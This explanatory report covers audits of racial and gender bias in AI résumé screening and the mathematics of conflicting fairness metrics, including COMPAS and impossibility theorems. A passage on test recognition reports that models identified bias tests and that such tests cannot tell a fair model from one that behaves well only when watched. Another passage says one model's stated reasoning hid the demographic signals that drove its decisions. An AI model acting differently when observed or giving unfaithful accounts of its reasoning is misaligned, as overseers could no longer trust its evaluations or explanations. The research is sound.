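These findings could be consistent with those of Gao and colleagues. The studies are most comparable on the yes-or-no hiring question. Vohra and Ravikiran's five models shortlisted Black-named applicants 0.2 points less often than White-named ones on average, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less to 0.2 points more. This range excludes an average gap as large as those in GPT-3.5-turbo or Llama-3.1-8B, but Vohra and Ravikiran tested neither model. The only model in both studies is Qwen3.5-397B, which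 favoured Black names by 1.04 points in Gao's audit. If it did so again and the other four models had no gap, the average would favour Black names by about 0.2 points, at the edge of the margin.

Each design covers a weakness of the other. Gao's audit used thousands of advertisements, so it could detect gaps of well under one point in a single model, but it used one prompt and one kind of answer. Vohra and Ravikiran varied the format and checked their test on gaps they had planted, but they used only 12 profiles per field and mostly pooled results across models. Neither audit shows that a particular employer's system is fair.

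### List position and recognising the test

In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. This was nearly twice the largest demographic effect of applicants' names on the same scale, but the margin of error is too wide to establish which effect was larger.

The direction of the order effect varies. In a November audit, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 210 résumés and found that they favoured applicants listed later. When two résumés differed in quality, Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger one 58 percent more often if it came second. When the stronger résumé came first, the model chose the weaker one more than half the time. Researchers who always list White-named applicants first could therefore mistake an order effect for racial bias, so they need to vary the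 order.

Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's disadvantaged castes and tribes with other Indian surnames and found no significant difference in scores, though individual scores sometimes differed widely. One model gave the same weakened IT résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers found such examples after the main analysis, and some went the other way, so they do not establish a caste bias. They do show that the same résumé can get very different scores under different names even when the average difference between the groups is near zero.

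Models can also recognise when they are being tested for bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier ranking requests and asked what the requests were for. When the four applicants had identical profiles and names that signalled different races, the models identified a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time without prompting, and every time when it was one of the listed answers. They also ranked these applicants equal every time.

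The models also ranked applicants equal every time when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and they interpreted those requests as bias tests just as often. The ties may therefore reflect the otherwise identical profiles rather than a preference hidden because of the test. Such a test cannot distinguish a fair model from one that behaves well only when observed.

Disguising the test appears to work, since models described the disguised rankings as bias tests in only 2 percent of unprompted answers. When a multiple-choice question listed that description, they chose it 70 percent of the time, but they also chose it 74 percent of the time for rankings with no demographic contrast, so listing it probably prompted the choice. Gao's audit never put the two versions of an applicant in one conversation, which makes recognition less likely, but the researchers did not ask the models whether they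 recognized the test.

### How the prompt and the task change the result

Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts, whereas a real employer may describe the company and how selective it is. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether such details matter. They found almost no bias with simple hiring prompts that told models not to discriminate. When they kept those instructions but added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants. With details about Meta, for example, Mistral Small's gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 points.

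Asking for reasons removed the racial gap in three commercial models, but the gap returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10 percent of candidates. The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but the gaps persisted after they deleted it. They cannot fully explain why the added details produce bias. But the evidence that prompts can change the size of the bias is strong, because the résumés and models stayed the same. Newer models might behave differently, and Vohra and Ravikiran's results cannot settle this because their prompts lacked such details.

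A recruiter could not have found this bias by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when researchers changed the signal of race or sex, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. People may also defer to a biased recommendation. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with a simulated biased model and followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time.

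Kitahara and Yamaguchi varied the wording of job advertisements and had six small models rate how well each job suited an applicant on a ten-point scale. Women averaged 7.53 for advertisements with words such as "supportive" and 6.72 for those with words such as "competitive", while men's scores did not change significantly. Compared with advertisements that welcomed under-represented groups, those with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered everyone's scores, by 2.20 points for Black applicants and 1.00 for White applicants.

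With the welcoming advertisements, the averages also differed by race, at 7.16 for white applicants and 8.45 for Black applicants. The prompts stated each applicant's race, and all six models were small enough to run on consumer hardware, so the results may not hold when a name only suggests race, or for larger models.

The group that has the advantage can change with the task. Most later models in Gao's audit favoured women for interviews, but in an audit published in November 2026, Keita and colleagues found higher salary estimates for men. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same, and gave them to five mostly older or small models. They had each model act once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the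 male versions, by between 0.98 and 2.82 percent. Differences by race were less consistent.

Besides name and pronouns, the male and female versions differed in how they described the person. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and a man a "technical" professional and "technical lead". On 300 résumés, the researchers varied these descriptions separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions for the rest. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more, so the full gap overstates how much the models responded to sex alone.

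### Dialect and word associations

Removing names would not prevent every kind of bias, because the way people write can also signal race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested this on models up to GPT-4 in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge a speaker's character from recordings in different dialects. They gave models short texts in African American English and in standard American English, some of them matched in meaning, and measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer.

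When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, its strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". When they asked about writers of African American English without mentioning race, the strongest associations included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". Models also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder case, chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used the dialect.

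Hofmann and colleagues argue that preference training with human raters hid models' racism without removing it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both trained this way, gave only positive associations when asked directly about African Americans and only negative ones in response to African American English. That fits the argument, but these models also differed from older ones in size and training text, so the evidence that models of that time had dialect prejudice is stronger than the evidence that this training hid it.

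Association tests also detect stereotypes indirectly. Psychologists measure how quickly people link groups with particular ideas. Language models have no comparable reaction time, so Bai and colleagues asked them to match words with names or groups. A model might have to assign words such as "professional" and "kitchen" to John or Sara. The study was first released as *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) and published in 2025. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), most of the models passed tests that asked about prejudice openly but still made stereotypical matches.

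Association tests are better evidence of what a model has learned from text than of how it will make decisions. They require the model to link words with people even when there is no good reason to, whereas a model reading a résumé has qualifications to consider. A stereotypical match therefore does not establish that the model would reject Sara for a job.

Newer models still make such associations. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested seven models on Straattaal, a Dutch youth language with words from several immigrant languages. All seven linked its words with names typical of people with a migration background, and the link was strongest in larger, newer models such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1. Naming the language and ethnic groups openly strengthened the effect, whereas direct questions in Hofmann's study produced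 more flattering answers. Part of the association may be accurate knowledge of who speaks Straattaal, but it becomes a problem if a model uses it to judge a speaker's ability.

These differences matter when reading *system cards*, the reports in which developers describe their tests of a new model. Bai and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly test for open, easily recognised bias. A model can score well on such a benchmark and still show dialect prejudice, or a gap that appears only in a realistic hiring prompt. To judge a bias result in a system card, readers need to know how the test signalled group membership, what task the model was given and how small a gap the test could detect.

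## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

When a system's users know what later happened to the people it scored, researchers can go beyond correspondence audits and compare the system's predictions with the outcomes in each group. The philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven ways to do this in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Some of them conflict mathematically, so a system that passes one test will usually fail another.

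### Six definitions

In the formulas below, *D* = 1 means the system flags or selects a person, *Y* = 1 means the outcome being predicted actually occurs, *S* is the score, and a and b are two groups. For example, P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, a) is the probability that the system flags a member of group a for whom the outcome does not occur.

**Demographic parity** requires equal rates of selection or flagging:

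P(*D* = 1 | a) = P(*D* = 1 | b).

Demographic parity addresses the complaint that a group gets too few of the jobs or too many of the investigations. US employment law uses a looser version, the impact ratio. The formula for demographic parity does not include the actual outcome, *Y*, so a system that predicted everyone's behaviour perfectly would still violate it if the groups had different base rates.

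**Equalised odds** requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, a) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, b) and P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, a) = P(*D* = 0 | *Y* = 1, b).

The complaint here comes from an innocent person who was more likely to be flagged than an innocent person in the other group. A weaker version of this metric, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal false negative rates.

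**Equal positive predictive value**, also called predictive parity, requires that flags be correct equally often:

P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *D* = 1, b).

If it fails, officials who treat all flags alike are acting on weaker evidence against one group than against the other.

**Calibration** applies the same idea to every score *s*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, a) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, b).

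A stricter form also requires both sides to equal *s*, so that 30 percent of people who score 0.3 have the outcome. Calibrated scores can still produce unequal predictive values. If everyone flagged in group a scored 0.9 and everyone flagged in group b scored 0.6, flags would be correct 90 percent of the time in group a and 60 percent in group b.

**Individual fairness**, which Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, ignores groups and requires similar scores for similar people. For any two people *x* and *x*′,

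|*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *d* measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the decision. It answers the applicant who asks why somebody just like her got a different result. Somebody has to choose *d*, and a biased choice makes the whole test biased.

**Counterfactual fairness** requires that a person's score would have been the same had she belonged to the other group. Write *S*(a) and *S*(b) for the scores she would get as a member of each group. For someone in group a with recorded traits *x*,

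P(*S*(a) = *s* | *x*, a) = P(*S*(b) = *s* | *x*, a).

The journalists who tested Rotterdam's model changed only the gender entry. A full counterfactual test would also change whatever the person's gender had influenced, such as work history. Doing so requires a causal theory that nobody can fully check.

### The COMPAS dispute

Most of the debate over these definitions goes back to COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. It rates defendants from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about arrests, work, housing, drug use and the criminal records of friends and family. The questionnaire does not ask about race. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

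ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how it obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for new arrests within two years. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", and ProPublica counted scores above 4 as higher risk. The percentages in this table are calculated from ProPublica's counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
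|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not rearrested | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, rearrested | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not rearrested | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who were not rearrested to have received a higher-risk rating, and white defendants who were rearrested were more likely than their Black counterparts to have received a low one. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues added that COMPAS was calibrated by race.

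Both calculations were right, and both can be made from the same four counts. For Black defendants, ProPublica divided the 805 false positives by the 1,795 people who were not rearrested. Northpointe's measure is the 1,369 true positives divided by the 2,174 people rated higher-risk. The two are easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, which is the false discovery rate. That rate was 37 percent for Black defendants and 41 percent for white defendants, the reverse of the disparity ProPublica found.

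ProPublica's choice of threshold does not explain the gap in false positives. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be false positives. A flaw in the data affects Northpointe's argument more than ProPublica's. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset contained too many people who had reoffended, which raised the overall two-year rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The extra reoffenders barely change the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people who did not reoffend, but they make flags look more reliable than they were.

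COMPAS was also much less well calibrated by sex than by race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that in the Broward data, fewer than half of the women who scored 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of the men. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that even a better version of COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides as long as the two groups had different rearrest rates and the predictions were imperfect.

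The proof only requires counting. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The outcome is true for *pN* of them, and the system finds all except the share it misses:

true positives = *pN* × (1 − FNR).

The outcome is false for the other (1 − *p*)*N* people, and the system flags some of them:

false positives = (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR.

Among flagged people, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. A predictive value of 70 percent, for example, means 30 false positives for every 70 true ones. Therefore

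(1 − *p*)*N* × FPR = *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing both sides by (1 − *p*)*N* gives the identity:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, a PPV of 70 percent and an FNR of 30 percent, but the base rates are 50 percent in one group and 30 percent in the other.

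| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome true | 500 | 300 |
| True positives | 350 | 210 |
| False negatives | 150 | 90 |
| False positives | 150 | 90 |
| True negatives | 350 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = 12.9% |

A developer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up something else. Flagging 210 innocent people in B instead of 90 would raise B's rate to 30 percent, but then only half of the flags in B would be correct. Or the developer could lower A's rate to B's 12.9 percent while keeping 70 percent of A's flags correct, but the system would then find only 150 of the 500 people in A for whom the outcome is true.

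In the COMPAS data, the difference in base rates would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate if both groups had the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR). The actual ratio was 1.9. It was higher because Black defendants had a lower FNR, though their slightly higher PPV partly offset this effect.

The system in the example also violates demographic parity, since it flags 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B. Equalising the error rates would not fix this: if both error rates were 30 percent in each group, the system would flag 50 percent of A and 42 percent of B. When base rates differ, equalised odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the system flags guilty and innocent people at the same rate, as a lottery would. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) reaches the same result.

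*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict, and extends the analysis to any finite checklist of criteria. It also proves that if base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from a model's inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, removes everything useful for prediction.

### The theorem for scores

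Chouldechova's identity applies once somebody has set a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within each group, in the strict form
- *balance for the positive class*, meaning that people for whom the outcome is true have the same average score in both groups
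- *balance for the negative class*, meaning the same for people for whom the outcome is false.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

The main step of the proof is short. Strict calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*. Let *u* be the average score of people for whom the outcome is true and *v* the average for everyone else. Then *p* = *pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*, which rearranges to

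*p*(1 − *u*) = (1 − *p*)*v*.

The balance conditions require the same *u* and *v* in both groups. With a base rate of 50 percent, the equation gives *v* = 1 − *u*. With a base rate of 30 percent, it gives *v* = (3/7)(1 − *u*). Both equations hold only if *u* is 1 and *v* is 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

When groups have equal base rates, a system can satisfy all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. It could satisfy them by giving everyone the same score, which would be of little use. The theorem also applies to judges and doctors who estimate risks without software.

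### What a developer can keep

According to Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, a developer can keep calibration and equalise one kind of error, but the result is no better than replacing some of an existing model's predictions at random. For example, suppose a calibrated score has these averages:

| | Group A (base rate 50%) | Group B (base rate 30%) |
|---|---|---|
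| Average score, people who reoffend | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Average score, people who do not | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The developer could equalise the top row by choosing half of A at random and giving each of them a score of 0.5, the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated, and A's reoffenders now average 0.60, like B's. But the people in A who do not reoffend now average 0.40, further from their counterparts in B than before. Some of them had low scores and now have 0.5 only because they were randomly chosen.

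Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show how to add up such gaps. Their result requires a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. The weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and in the two average scores equals

average squared error × [P(A | *Y* = 1) − P(A | *Y* = 0)].

They call this product the "total unfairness budget". With 1,000 people in each group, A has 500 of the 800 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,200 people who don't reoffend, so the difference in brackets is 0.625 − 0.417 = 0.208. The original scores have an average squared error of 0.135, which gives a budget of 0.028. The random replacement raises the error to 0.16 and the budget to 0.033.

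A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged therefore only moves unfairness from one measure to another, while more accurate scores reduce the total. But the total can be small even when individual gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results concern exact equality, so they do not rule out small gaps on several metrics at once. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, a system with a PPV of 95 percent and an FNR of 5 percent would have false positive rates of 5.0 and 2.1 percent, a gap of about 3 points instead of 17. Closer base rates also narrow the gap. At 50 and 45 percent, the original PPV and FNR give false positive rates of 30 and 24.5 percent.

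Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. What counts as near depends on the case. Elzayn and Goldin cite a 2023 study by Bell and colleagues, which found that tolerating small violations often made it possible to meet several criteria at once in practice, especially with more accurate models.

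The theorems also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police arrest 90 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates will be 36 and 24 percent, so the metrics will appear to conflict even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

Courts faced this problem long before COMPAS. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), Oklahoma used drunk-driving arrest figures to defend a law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Justice Brennan replied that police might arrest reckless young men but escort reckless young women home.

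Corbett-Davies and Goel think that some of the difference in Broward is real, because 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences, for which arrest records are probably more reliable. That is a reasonable inference, but the fairness metrics cannot confirm it, because every metric that uses *Y* inherits the errors in *Y*. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a better result on such a metric does not establish justice if the labels came from discriminatory judgments. For example, in a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, cited in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), resampling the data to equalise base rates appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10 percent remained when the researchers used data from audit studies.

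Demographic parity does not use *Y*, so it avoids this problem. In the arrest example, flagging equal shares of both groups would be right. This is a good reason to prefer demographic parity where outcome records are unreliable, but not where they are reliable and base rates really differ.

### Hedden's coins

Some of the conflicting metrics may not measure fairness at all. Hedden argues that only calibration within groups could be a necessary condition of fair prediction. He imagines giving people coins at random, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then assigning the people at random to two rooms. An algorithm uses the label on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Nobody could make better predictions, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in.

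Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
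| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates ten of Hedden's eleven criteria, all except calibration. It makes more mistakes in Room B because the coins there are harder to predict, but it seems absurd to say that it wrongs the people in that room. Hedden also argues for calibration directly. If a score of 0.7 indicated a different risk for each group, people with the same score would be treated differently because of their group.

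Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that a coin's label is information about that coin, whereas a defendant's score comes from data about similar people. They argue that group metrics may still be necessary for fairness in predictions like the defendant's, which include most predictions in data science. Hedden had partly anticipated this by replacing the coins with real behaviour, such as loan defaults, while still assigning people to rooms at random. But he assumes that each score is the correct probability for that individual, which nobody can verify for a real defendant. Race is also not assigned at random. As Hedden acknowledges, it affects people's lives and therefore the facts that a model receives about them.

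In another reply, Lily Hu challenged the idea that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2025 that a score calibrated for one pair of groups will be miscalibrated for others unless it is perfectly accurate. COMPAS, for example, was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. If fairness required calibration for every possible group, no imperfect score could be fair, so Hedden's criterion needs an account of which groups matter.

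Other philosophers have looked for a substitute. Benjamin Eva proposes that the difference between two groups' average scores should match the difference between their base rates. In *Spanning in and Spacing out?*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) defend a weaker condition called Spanning, which requires only that a group's base rate lie somewhere between its lowest and highest scores. Replacing calibration with Spanning avoids the conflict with equalised odds, but it allows most scores to be far from the base rate. For example, a group with a base rate of 30 percent would satisfy Spanning if one member scored 0.2 and everyone else scored 0.9.

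A lender can also discriminate seriously with a calibrated score. Suppose a bank scores applicants by neighbourhood alone. In one neighbourhood 20 percent of borrowers default, so the bank gives everyone there a score of 0.2 and refuses them all. If it had looked at their incomes and credit histories, it would have found that half have a 5 percent risk and half a 35 percent risk. If minority and majority applicants within the neighbourhood default equally often, the score is calibrated by race. But if most minority applicants live there, the bank has used the score to turn away many who would have repaid. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this with *redlining*, the illegal practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and note that a careless developer could produce the same effect by leaving out useful inputs. Hedden does not claim that calibration is sufficient for fairness, so the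 example is no objection to his argument, but it does show that a court learns little from hearing that a score is calibrated.

### Hellman's case for error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that the two sides of the COMPAS dispute were measuring different things. Equal predictive value concerns how confident an official should be in a score. Fairness usually concerns what the official does next, which also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than wrongly ordering someone to pay damages.

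Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants in the COMPAS data. It looks as if the courts had used a system that counted wrongly detaining a Black defendant as a minor harm and wrongly detaining a white one as a serious harm. Openly setting a different standard of proof for each race would plainly be discrimination.

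She concedes that this appearance can mislead, because the ratio also depends on the groups' base rates. She treats a gap as a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate further. The arrest data may be skewed, or the system may be *compounding injustice*, which means using the effects of an earlier wrong to justify another burden. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board that counts the abuse against them may predict accurately and still compound injustice.

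Philosophers have recently developed related views. Babic and Johnson King (2025, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) argue that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they too treat unequal error ratios as preliminary evidence that equal care is missing. Lazar and Stone (2023) call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Their test has a practical advantage, since developers can improve any model that fails it.

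### When the mix of risks changes

Error rates can differ between groups even when a system applies the same standard to everyone, and this is the most serious objection to comparing them. Economists call the problem *infra-marginality*. It arises because error rates depend on everyone in a group, including people far above or below the threshold, but only decisions about people close to the threshold reveal the standard.

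Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50 percent, and its risk estimates are correct. In group A, 500 people have a 60 percent risk and 500 have a 20 percent risk. In group B, 200 people have a 60 percent risk and 800 have a 20 percent risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 500 | 200 |
| Detained, would not have reoffended | 200 | 80 |
| Everyone who would not have reoffended | 600 | 720 |
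| False positive rate | 33.3% | 11.1% |

People with the same risk get the same treatment, but the false positive rate is three times as high in A as in B. The court could raise B's rate to match A's by detaining 200 of B's low-risk people, while equally low-risk people in A go free. Or it could lower A's rate by releasing 333 of A's high-risk people, of whom about 200 would reoffend. If many of their victims would also belong to A, this might harm the group it was meant to help.

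The false positive rate can also improve without helping anyone. If police brought 600 more low-risk people from A to court, the court would release them all and A's rate would fall from 33.3 to 18.5 percent, but the same 500 people would still be in jail.

Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everyone, with exceptions where a decision has wider effects, such as when lending changes the long-run distribution of wealth. Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, since a calibrated tool will almost always produce unequal rates when base rates differ.

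The example shows that unequal error rates do not prove discrimination, but it is not enough to defend a particular system, because it assumes that the risk estimates are correct. In practice, the mix of estimated risks in a group depends on which inputs the developer chose and which outcomes were recorded. The bank that scored by neighbourhood could also say that it applied one threshold to everyone. Hellman's recommendation to investigate a gap in error rates is still sound, because only an investigation can distinguish a real difference in risk from a bad target or missing inputs.

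### Who bears the cost of an error

The harm of an error depends on what the score is used for. Chouldechova gives the example of the PCRA, a score meant to help American federal courts reduce reoffending among people under supervision. Someone the PCRA wrongly rates as high risk may get extra support, whereas the same error by COMPAS may lead to months in jail.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing the metric by use. For a screening test that leads to follow-up tests, equal false negative rates may matter most, because a missed patient doesn't get them. The document favours equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor reads against a single threshold. Choosing by use is more convincing than any universal ranking, because the metrics don't measure how harmful each error is. Amsterdam had to make such a choice for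 its welfare fraud model.

Comparing the harm from each type of error does not settle every case, because the errors harm different people. A false positive in a detention decision harms the defendant, while a false negative may harm a future victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that put the cost of a false negative at between 2.6 and more than 15 times that of a false positive, but a defendant might reasonably reject those weights. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and proposes measuring how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between and within groups. That would require data on how detention affects someone's job and family, which a confusion matrix does not include.

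All these metrics may miss some moral differences. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares a predictive algorithm with one that processes camera footage. Both have unequal error rates across racial groups, and race influences the output of both, so both fail statistical and counterfactual tests. Yet the paper argues that they differ morally for reasons other than error rates or the causal influence of race.

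For decisions that punish people, the strongest argument is for using calibration and false positive rates together. If a score is miscalibrated by race, a single threshold is stricter for one group, so calibration is a reasonable minimum once somebody has checked the recorded outcomes. The false positive rate shows how often innocent people in each group are wrongly flagged. If the gap between groups is large, better inputs or a more accurate model might narrow it. Detaining more innocent people from the group with the lower rate would also close the gap, but it wouldn't help anyone. Hedden points out that institutions can also change what they do with a prediction. A court that cannot equalize its error rates can make the errors less harmful, for instance by sending high-risk defendants reminders of their court dates instead of jailing them.

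## Methods for correcting bias, and Amsterdam's attempt to use them

Developers who find a gap between groups can change the training data, the training procedure, or the way scores become decisions. Amsterdam changed the data for a welfare fraud model. The correction worked in testing, but when the city tried the model on real applications, gaps appeared in the opposite direction.

### Reweighing the data

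*Reweighing*, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012, changes how much each training record counts. A record from group *a* with outcome *y* gets the weight

*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*)P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*).

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would combine this group with this outcome if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is the actual share.

Suppose a bank's loan officers approved 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B. Half of all the records come from A and half are approvals, so approvals from A would make up 25 percent of the records if approval were unrelated to group. They make up 30 percent, so each of these records gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83.

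| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| A, refused | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B, approved | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| B, refused | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After weighting, approvals make up the same share of decisions in both groups, with no labels changed. This is a sensible correction if the loan officers discriminated, but it makes the predictions less accurate if the groups really differ in the outcome.

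In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to measure whom reweighing harms. The simulated disease affected 13.5 percent of a minority, which made up a fifth of the population, and 10 percent of everyone else. All the labels were accurate. Reweighing narrowed the gap in false negative rates from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from missing more sick people in the minority. The minority's false negative rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in missed cases.

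Reweighing reduces accuracy mostly for the minority because it moves every group's predictions towards the overall rate. Here that rate is 10.7 percent, close to the majority's 10 percent but well below the minority's 13.5 percent. If doctors had failed to record many of a group's cases, the group's recorded rate would be too low, and reweighing might raise its predictions towards the truth. Developers therefore need to know whether the labels are accurate before they use reweighing.

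### Changing the training or the thresholds

Developers can also penalise or limit the gap in error rates between groups during training. In the earlier example, training made an adjustment that lowered group A's error rate from 2 to 1.5 percent and raised B's from 20 to 24, because overall error fell from 3.8 to 3.75 percent. A *fairness penalty* adds some multiple of the gap between groups to the error that training minimises. If the developer adds a tenth of the gap, the adjustment raises the total from 5.6 to 6.0, so training no longer makes it. A *fairness constraint* instead sets a maximum gap, such as 5 points, and rules out any model that exceeds it.

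Too large a penalty can harm one group without helping the other. If the developer adds the whole gap, the original model's total is 21.8. A model that is wrong about 20 percent of both groups has a total of 20, so it would be selected, even though it makes ten times as many errors about A and no fewer about B.

The third method leaves the model unchanged and gives each group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues proposed this in 2016 as a way to achieve equal opportunity or equalised odds. Suppose 70 percent of the people who would repay a loan score above 60 in group A and above 50 in group B. A lender that sets the threshold at 60 for A and 50 for B gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan in both groups. To achieve equalised odds as well, the lender usually has to choose between two thresholds at random for some applicants.

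Group thresholds are easy to adopt because an organisation can apply them even to a model it has bought and cannot retrain. But an applicant from B who scores 55 gets a loan and an applicant from A with the same score does not, because of their groups. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that under US law, a decision-maker commits *disparate treatment* by discriminating intentionally or by explicitly taking a protected characteristic into account. In Europe, different thresholds may amount to direct discrimination, which is hard to justify. Reweighing and penalties are probably easier to defend, because they need group membership only during training, so the finished model can treat identical applications alike.

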